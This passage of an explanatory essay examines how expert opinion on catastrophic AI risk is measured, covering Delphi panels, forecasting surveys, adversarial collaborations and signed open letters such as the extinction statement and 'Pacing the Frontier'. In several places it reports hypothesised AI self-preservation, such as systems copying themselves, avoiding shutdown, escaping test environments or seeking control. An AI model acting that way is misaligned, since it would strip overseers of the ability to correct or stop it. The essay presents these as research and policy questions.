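Organisers also have to decide how much agreement counts as a consensus. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set two conditions for ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. At least 90% of the answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. If 100 experts rate how vulnerable hospitals are to some risk, and 55 answer 4 while the rest answer 3 or 5, there is no consensus, even though every answer is within one point of the median.

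### What 272 experts agreed on

Saeri's team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran its study in three rounds from September to November 2025. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, a safety organisation or a policy think tank, or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people from its own database and from participants' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Of the 272 who took part, 214 stayed for all three rounds, and nine came from frontier companies.

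The panel was made up of people who work on AI's harms and included very few of the people who build the most capable systems. Such a group has the usual selection effect, and participants also rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, which may well be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The experts considered 24 kinds of risk. For each one they knew, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments add no new safeguards.

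| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralised power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order within the table means little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. Misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend, is the category closest to loss of control. It came out at about 17%, or 9% if companies and governments make "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks.

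Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is the easiest to reach. The team set it at $10 billion in a pilot test, then raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm. NDTV's report condensed this into a single 10% chance of catastrophe, but the panel never gave an overall figure. If the table's estimates are right, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5%, the estimate for the first row alone. The rows can't be added to get an overall figure, because one event could fall under several headings. Even with pragmatic safeguards, no risk fell below 5%. This may partly reflect the format, because respondents had five boxes to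 fill and could answer zero only by deliberately leaving the last one empty.

The experts agreed most about who is in danger and who should act. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. They agreed most often when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", with answers meeting the consensus threshold 81% of the time, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable".

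The experts agreed much less about how severe the harms could be. Saeri and colleagues report that they "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and centralised power than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. The team did not apply its consensus threshold to severity, because the experts spread their points over several levels instead of picking one. An average of 21.5% is therefore an aggregate estimate, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a consensus.

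The panel did not agree on priorities either. Each person could name three top concerns from the full list, so if they had chosen at random, 12.5% of the panel would have named each risk on average. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%.

Delphi panels can be far smaller than this one. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 US experts on which laws and policies would make such events less likely. Alhajjar also co-authored the larger study. In a field this small, two panels can easily draw on the same circle of people, and when they do, agreement between them is weaker evidence.

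### A panel with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, runs a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are chosen for their record of accurate forecasts rather than for knowledge of AI, so their answers offer a check on Saeri's panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from a survey wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

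One question was whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, but the median member of the public gave it only 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks, or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The death threshold is low enough that a single airliner crash caused by AI would meet it.

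The closest question to extinction that the panel answered was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people alive, or roughly 800 million, within five years. Forecasters had to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant by then, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

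| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts thought that by 2050 an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was more likely than not, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was unlikely even if AI improves very fast. A committee that heard only the 62% would be badly misled about what these experts expect. Quoting the 10% for 2100 without mentioning that it assumes rapid progress would be just as misleading, since the figure for slow progress is a fifth of that.

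Saeri's panel seems to have been considerably more alarmed about the next few years. Both groups of forecasters at the institute gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. The median expert put the chance of that event at 62%, which implies very roughly a 16% chance by 2031. Saeri's experts gave a higher probability to harm from dangerous capabilities alone, even though the harm mostly had to be much worse to count. The definitions account for some of the difference, because Saeri's team also counted political damage and harm that builds up without any single event. But Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

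In the institute's results, the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about the smaller event. So they do not play down every danger, and any large gap between the two groups must concern something more extreme.

### Arguments that changed few minds

The institute had measured that gap four years earlier. In late 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts spent months estimating threats to humanity and trying to persuade each other, which could earn them money. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider it the most elaborate exercise of its kind, and quote its results to criticise them. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates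 also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The organisers concluded that "few minds were changed".

Perhaps the participants had too many topics to cover and too little reason to engage with opponents. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, and reported the outcome in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Half were concerned domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (which paid for the project) and by others in the effective altruism movement. The other half were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31.

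The median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said even these small changes had little to do with the arguments they had heard.

According to the institute, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. One reader of the summary noticed an exception. The sceptics had left out the first point in the concerned group's own account of its position, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. This omission is important because the argument depends on which outcome is treated as the default. If survival is the default, each additional thing that must go wrong makes extinction less likely, but if survival depends on a series of successes,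 each additional success required makes survival less likely.

The groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI can do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. But participants expected even a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. They expected most of their disagreement to remain after several years of evidence.

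The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed more on other questions. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). They also gave fairly similar chances (30% for the sceptics, 40% for the concerned) that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. They differed largely on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

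The institute traces part of this to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group had in mind what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. In theory, this is roughly where stubborn disagreement should come from. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann, who proved that perfectly rational people can't knowingly continue to disagree about a probability if they began with identical assumptions. The participants in the collaboration knew each other's estimates very well but had begun with different assumptions, and an argument about AI doesn't easily alter someone's general sense of how fast the world changes.

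A typical AI researcher may be much less committed than these 22 people, whom the organisers picked *because* they disagreed, and so may be more open to changing their mind. People do change their minds more often in other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had worked with an opponent described some change of belief, 24% described none, and about 41% said it was complicated. But such scholars can often design a study together to see who was right, which nobody can do with extinction.

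### What the two sides disagree about

Severin Field's February 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that people's opinions about AI tend to cluster. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. Those who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The opposing group expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field describes the first group as seeing AI as a controllable tool and the second as seeing it as an uncontrollable agent. The sample was fairly evenly divided between the two views, with 51% expecting such drives to emerge and 35% confident that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI.

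Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They took the transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview show, and used AI language models to break each guest's case about AI into its premises. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one and used the models to find where the two contradict each other. A "root" disagreement is one that would remain even if the others were resolved.

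| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests disagreed mostly about mechanisms and forecasts. They spent much of their time on present facts but disagreed about them far less often than that would suggest. The rest of the disagreements were about definitions.

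For example, both LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. He thinks personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy answers that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to have no bugs for a century or more, and that there is no second chance after such a failure.

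The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because one host chose all the guests and not all of them are AI researchers. Someone who made several arguments also appears in many more pairs than someone who made one. Some of the language models' labels are also debatable. For example, they classified Yampolskiy's claim that there is no second chance as a statement of current fact, though it could equally be a forecast. Human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, which is good evidence that the extraction was accurate but weaker evidence that the models sorted the disagreements correctly. Still, the general finding matches that of the adversarial collaboration, which used different people and a very different method.

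Koçak and colleagues reach the hopeful conclusion that disagreements about forecasts and mechanisms can shrink as evidence comes in, whereas disagreements about values would need negotiation. The adversarial collaboration suggests that resolving even the first kind could take a long time, because its participants also disagreed about forecasts and mechanisms and expected the evidence of the next several years to settle very little.

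### Whether the worried know something the others don't

Field's survey is best known for its findings on how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well. (The abstract mistakenly says that only 21% "had heard of" it.) Those who knew the least about such ideas also worried the least. For example, 41% of those less familiar with research on how to supervise systems more capable than humans thought that people could always just turn off the AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it.

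Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. It doesn't follow that the worried are right because they have read the research.

But people also choose to study what worries them. Someone who finds the first article about rogue AI unconvincing will probably not read many more, while someone frightened by it may change careers to work on the problem. People who know the subject well would therefore tend to be more worried whether or not the danger is real. People who know the most about astrology are probably more likely than average to believe in it, but few people take this as evidence that it works.

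The link in Field's data is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23 squared). Much of this correlation may come from the safety researchers, who made up about 9% of respondents (ten people at most) and mostly came from the fellowship that funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. A correlation among the academics alone would be more informative.

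A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether they start to worry. Field had his respondents read one of four short texts, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the risks and one that didn't mention them. Responses shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the material, and their estimates moved by two hundredths of a percentage point. The people who came to hear Soares at Harvard did change their views, but they were already worried enough to attend.

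This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. One commenter on the collaboration went further, arguing that if a complicated argument can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. I would be more cautious, since a good record in one field may not carry over to AI. The reference site You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. That error gives us less reason to defer to them about extinction, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about it.

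Field's result does justify a modest adjustment. If researchers have never come across the main arguments for a danger, their lack of concern is weak evidence against those arguments. This applies to many sceptics in ordinary surveys, but hardly to those who spent two months debating the subject.

### Two readings of the disagreement

Policymakers have to decide what to make of the experts even if neither debate nor reading produces agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares, who see the disagreement as the mark of an immature field, admit on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that immaturity is usually a good sign. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, because that requires a detailed understanding of how the bomb works. AI developers can do without such understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that disagreement would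 be no comfort if physicists could "grow" ever larger bombs in the same way, with two-thirds of the most distinguished among them warning of radiation and the rest calling the warning ridiculous.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the disagreement is a reason to keep the probabilities out of policy altogether. They accept that forecasting may be useful to researchers and companies. But they argue that a government that restricts what people can do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification, and that an expert estimate of 10% does not provide one unless someone can explain where the number comes from.

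They see three ways to defend a probability. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but no past case resembles human extinction from AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how the size of an impact relates to its frequency, and can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory exists for the loss of control over AI. The third is personal judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster has been right before.

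Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show how well someone forecasts very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000, but their scores would be almost identical because the error affects only the rarest events. Under a common scoring method (the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome), Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring better. In their example, the two forecast different events, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both forecast the same events, a rough calculation puts the number at around a hundred thousand, but no individual has a record that long either.

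They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about existential risk. Some scoring rules also give an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says "zero" and is wrong, so a number above zero is safer. This part of the case is weaker because superforecasters, who belong to that community and know the scoring rules especially well, gave the lower estimates in the tournament.

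*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities are useful for policy even when the event is unique, partly because they make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately. The argument is convincing for AI progress and for events like the one to which the institute's experts gave 62%, since much of the answer will be known within a decade or two. For extinction, the argument faces the problem of the two forecasters.

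I think Aryeh Englander makes the better objection, in a reader's comment on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse, either. Englander accepts the essay's practical proposal that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

The two readings share more than their conclusions suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares think that no mature theory of these systems exists, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the probabilities for much the same reason. Each pair could also use the other's point to support its own conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that experts in an immature field can't predict doom with any confidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that developers who can't estimate the risk shouldn't be building the machines. They disagree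 about who has to justify themselves first, those who want to restrict AI or those who want to build it. That is a question about policy, the last of the five claims, and better forecasts of extinction would not answer it.

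## Signed statements and what a list of names shows

Experts who can't agree on a probability after eight weeks of debate may still sign the same statement. A signed statement is a public text, such as an open letter, that people endorse by adding their names. In a survey, respondents give their own answers and the researchers report all of them. With a signed statement, organisers write the text first, then publish the names of the people who accept it.

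### From draft to publication

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he initiated the extinction statement of May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it. According to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the organisers first shared the text with a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the AI companies, where some employees signed it.

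The first signatories help to attract others. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, signed the pause letter of March 2023 even though he disagreed with both its request and its reasons. He thought that "given the main signatories" it could make an impact.

Companies can also help draft statements about themselves. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", the statement that AI company employees published in July 2026. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026).

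Organisers then have to check that the signatories are real, which the Center for AI Safety did by email or personal contact. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, had more trouble. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports that the early list included people impersonating Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun. Altman's name came back even after the organisers said they had tightened their checks, and the rapper Ja Rule seemed to have signed too, according to Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. The institute stopped displaying new names while it vetted them.

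These checks can show that a person signed, but not that they read the text or know the subject. The order of the names can also mislead. On the website for the superintelligence statement of October 2025, signatories are asked to rate one another, and those they consider most notable are listed first. The first names a reader sees are the most famous signatories, who may not be the most expert.

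Finally, organisers tell the press what the list means. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* aims only to make it widely known that a growing number of experts and public figures take some severe risks seriously. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went much further, describing the signatories as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, which a list of names can't do.

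### Why short and general texts gather more names

Suppose 1,000 researchers would sign one general sentence, and each specific demand added to it loses a tenth of the remaining signers. After ten demands, 349 would remain, and after 30, 42. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that he didn't want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The extinction statement has 22 words, and Roose reports that it was kept short to unite experts who might disagree about specific risks or remedies.

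In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praises three choices in the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". The letter calls for preparations to slow AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. It uses the word "pace" where earlier campaigns used "pause". It also does not spell out the full scale of the danger, so people could sign without accepting any particular view of it.

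Nate Soares objected to the same choices. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean AI models that break out of test environments, while many signatories meant machines that replace humanity. He wanted the text to call for an option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi also prefers that wording, but thinks many signatories would not have signed a text that included the word "stop". Both think the ambiguity was deliberate. It let people with different views sign the same text, as the phrase "reproductive rights" did for governments in Cairo.

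### What each text commits its signatories to

| Text | Names | What they endorsed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 1,100 at launch, later 31,810 | A halt of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | How likely a disaster is |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Over 350 at launch | Making extinction risk from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | The probability, the period, the cause and the remedy |
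| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 700 at launch, later over 50,000 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and public support | Who decides that these conditions have been met |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 at launch, later 1,386 | US support for international tools to pace automated AI development | Whether and when to use the tools |

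The pause letter makes versions of the second and third of the five claims, that AI could do large-scale harm and that humans could lose control of it. Its opening refers to "profound risks to society and humanity", and it describes systems that even their creators can't reliably control. It also makes the fifth claim by demanding a specific policy. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*, names two of the best-known signatories. Few people from the leading AI companies signed the letter.

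Those companies were much better represented on the extinction statement. Altman signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories include Hinton, Bengio, a member of Congress and Bill Gates. They endorsed something close to the fourth claim, that extinction-level risk exceeds some figure, but the statement gives no figure. It says that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority and doesn't name a policy.

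People who signed that sentence hold very different views of the danger. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, collects comments from eleven of them. Bengio gave about a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Hendrycks gave more than 80%. Paul Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 20% chance that most humans die in that time. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." The definitions and dates vary, so some of these estimates may be closer than they look. Still, a legislator can't tell from a signature which of these views the signatory holds.

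Its defenders can reply that the exact figure makes no difference to what should be done. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI took this position before the New York City Council in October 2026. The Indian Express quotes Dwyer as saying that a 1%, 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe would be equally unacceptable. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the number out of a statement about priorities, but it is a judgement about how much risk to accept, not evidence that experts agree on the size of the risk.

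The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) makes the strongest demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This puts the burden of proof on developers, so continued disagreement among experts would keep the ban in place. The statement doesn't claim that scientists already agree on the danger, and it mentions extinction only in a separate paragraph of context.

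Many signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence do not claim expertise. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) lists Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon alongside Geoffrey Hinton. The institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on launch day. A list this broad is decent evidence of concern across the political spectrum, but a poor guide to expert opinion.

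The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" are the people closest to the technology. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They say there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities outrunning human understanding or control, which is the weaker form of the third claim, and they do not mention extinction. Their request is a cautious version of the fifth claim, since someone who opposes any slowdown today could still want the means to carry one out later.

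None of these four texts is mainly about harm that AI already does.

On 28 September 2026, Pachocki, Hinton, Bengio, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and 18 others published a paper. Exame, a Brazilian business magazine, reported its warning under the title *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. According to some tentative extrapolations in the paper, AI could by mid-2028 automate research projects that take months. Co-authors are answerable for an argument that other researchers can check, so joining a paper is usually a stronger commitment than signing a one-sentence statement. The collaboration between employees of rival companies and academics is also notable. However, the 22 co-authors chose to write together, so they are not a representative sample of their field. The extrapolation about automated research also does not show whether humans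 would lose control.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signatories whether they had meant what they signed. They emailed the first hundred people on the list who had public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT (*Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

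Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Elon Musk also said publicly that he never expected anyone to heed the call for a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*).

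Most of them had signed the letter to draw attention to the issue. Some wanted regulators to act, and others hoped to inform the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Many worried more about false information and lost jobs than about extinction. At the other extreme, James Koppel, a software specialist, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build such systems.

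Every signatory the students heard from thought AI development was moving too fast, and none thought it should be left entirely to the free market. These shared views are weaker than the letter's text, and they concern policy more than the probability of any disaster.

The study has limits, which Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. It was a course paper without peer review, and 37 replies from a list of tens of thousands is a tiny sample. Most of the early signatories had also received a personal request from the institute, and people who found the letter later and signed it unprompted may have agreed with more of it. Still, the study is enough to show that some people sign a long text despite objecting to some of its demands, so a signature can't be read as agreement with every line.

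The organisers of an open letter can't settle afterwards what its signatories meant. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research, but also that its answers don't necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

### The missing denominator

A survey like the one by AI Impacts has a response rate, but a signed statement shows only how many people signed. If 350 people sign, the organisers may have asked 400 people or 10,000. For these statements, outsiders don't know how many people the organisers asked, how many refused, or how many refused because they disagreed.

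People may be missing from a list because, for example, they reject the claim, dislike one word, distrust the organisers or never saw the invitation.

"Pacing the Frontier" comes closest to showing what share of a group signed, because its signatories all work for a few companies. One day after publication, thezvi passed on a rough estimate of that share by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

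| Company | Employees | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

The views of the other 25,000 employees, the 96% who did not sign, are unknown. We cannot conclude that they disagreed, because the totals presumably include sales and office staff and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. We also cannot say that "AI company employees" in general want a way to slow down. The difference between companies is hard to interpret too, because Anthropic's staff may worry more, or signing may be easier at a company whose chief executive has signed.

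A long list of signatures can exist alongside expert consensus on the opposite view. The best-known case is the Oregon Petition, which a small private institute in Oregon began to circulate in 1998. Its signatories declared that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that greenhouse gases from human activity would cause catastrophic heating. The organisers eventually counted 31,487 names, 9,029 of them with doctorates, and the pause letter has almost the same total number of names.

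The main requirement for signing was a degree in science or a related field. More than ten million Americans had one, so the list covered about 0.3% of the people who could have signed it. The organisers counted only 39 climatologists among the signatories. As with the pause letter, jokers added false names, including a Spice Girl's. The organisers had also sent out an article laid out like a paper in the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The Academy then publicly dissociated itself from the petition.

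In 2001, Scientific American took a random sample of 30 from the 1,400 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only one of them was an active climate researcher. Six would no longer sign, three didn't remember the petition, one had died and five did not answer. Oreskes's sample of research abstracts from those years contained no rejection of the consensus. The petition could suggest a divided field only because most of its signatories worked outside it.

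The AI statements improve on this because their signatories are more relevant than engineers and physicians. Hinton and Bengio are among the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" work at the companies that build the systems. But their signatures don't show what their colleagues think.

### What the signatures do show

After the extinction statement was published in May 2023, it was no longer credible to call concern about extinction from AI fringe or to say that nobody serious shared it. A few counterexamples are enough to refute such a claim, whatever share of experts they represent, and the statement had hundreds of signatories, including Hinton and Bengio. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in the AI community wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", while many others had voiced their concerns in private.

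A signature is stronger evidence when signing could harm the signer. Krueger says that extinction was a taboo topic for most of his career, and that researchers feared that discussing it would hurt their careers. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. The Hill reports that six of them withheld their names. An anonymous signature is harder to check, but the six signers' wish for anonymity suggests that they expected a penalty.

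Some signatories probably had less to lose by July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", so employees who signed it were publicly agreeing with their employers. A coordinated slowdown would also bind competitors, so it would hurt each company less than stopping alone. Some critics think the warnings serve the companies. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes a post by the linguist Emily Bender, who compared the extinction statement to someone shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy and biased systems. Her suspicion applies less well to academics and retired scientists, who have no AI products to promote, and this is a good reason to give their signatures more weight than those of chief executives.

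### The people who dissent in public

Signed statements leave out dissenters, who have to make their case elsewhere. Neither the dissenters nor the signatories all hold the same position.

LeCun denies that advanced AI would want to take over. In 2023 he told the BBC that the fear was "preposterously ridiculous" and that people were projecting human nature onto machines. He also argued that nobody can yet say how to make human-level AI safe because it doesn't exist, just as nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers solved that problem as they built the engines. The analogy depends on having time to learn from failures, but Benjamin Rosman, one of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thinks that with AI people may "only have one shot at getting something right".

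Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, objects both to forecasts of AI catastrophe and to proposals to slow development. In 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When the pause letter appeared, he called the moratorium a terrible idea because better models would help people in areas such as education and health care. He added that only governments could enforce a halt, and they did not understand the technology. In response to the extinction statement, he said AI could help solve threats to humanity such as pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and concluded that development should go faster. His reply matters for policy even if he is wrong about the danger, because a slowdown would also delay whatever protection AI can provide. But it doesn't show that the risk from AI itself is small.

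Bender belongs to another group of critics, who accept that AI does harm and want more regulation. Shortly after the pause letter, which had cited their research, she and her co-authors Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply objecting to the letter's emphasis on imagined "digital minds". They wanted rules to make companies disclose how they train their systems and take responsibility for the results. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related criticism in an essay whose title called the letter "misleading" and its dangers "sci-fi". On the first of the five claims, these critics are more worried than many signatories.

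More recent dissent has come from powerful people outside research. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, describing the concerns as anything from trivial to a "hoax". Huang knows the industry extremely well, but his company would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Anyone who discounts Amodei's signature because of his financial interests should discount Huang's dissent as well.

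Sceptics have also gathered signatures. In July 2023, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it, about as many as later signed "Pacing the Frontier".

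## Scientific assessments and how they report disagreement

A scientific assessment is a report in which an appointed group of experts reviews what is known about a question. It takes much longer to write than an open letter, but it lets the experts explain their reasons, grade the evidence and admit where they disagree. United Nations University (2025), in a policy brief on the history of such groups, argues that they may help countries handle new technologies, "but only if they are well structured and fit for purpose". Structure matters most when the experts are divided, because a group that has to publish a single text can easily hide its disagreements or include only statements that nobody disputes.

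### How the climate panel works

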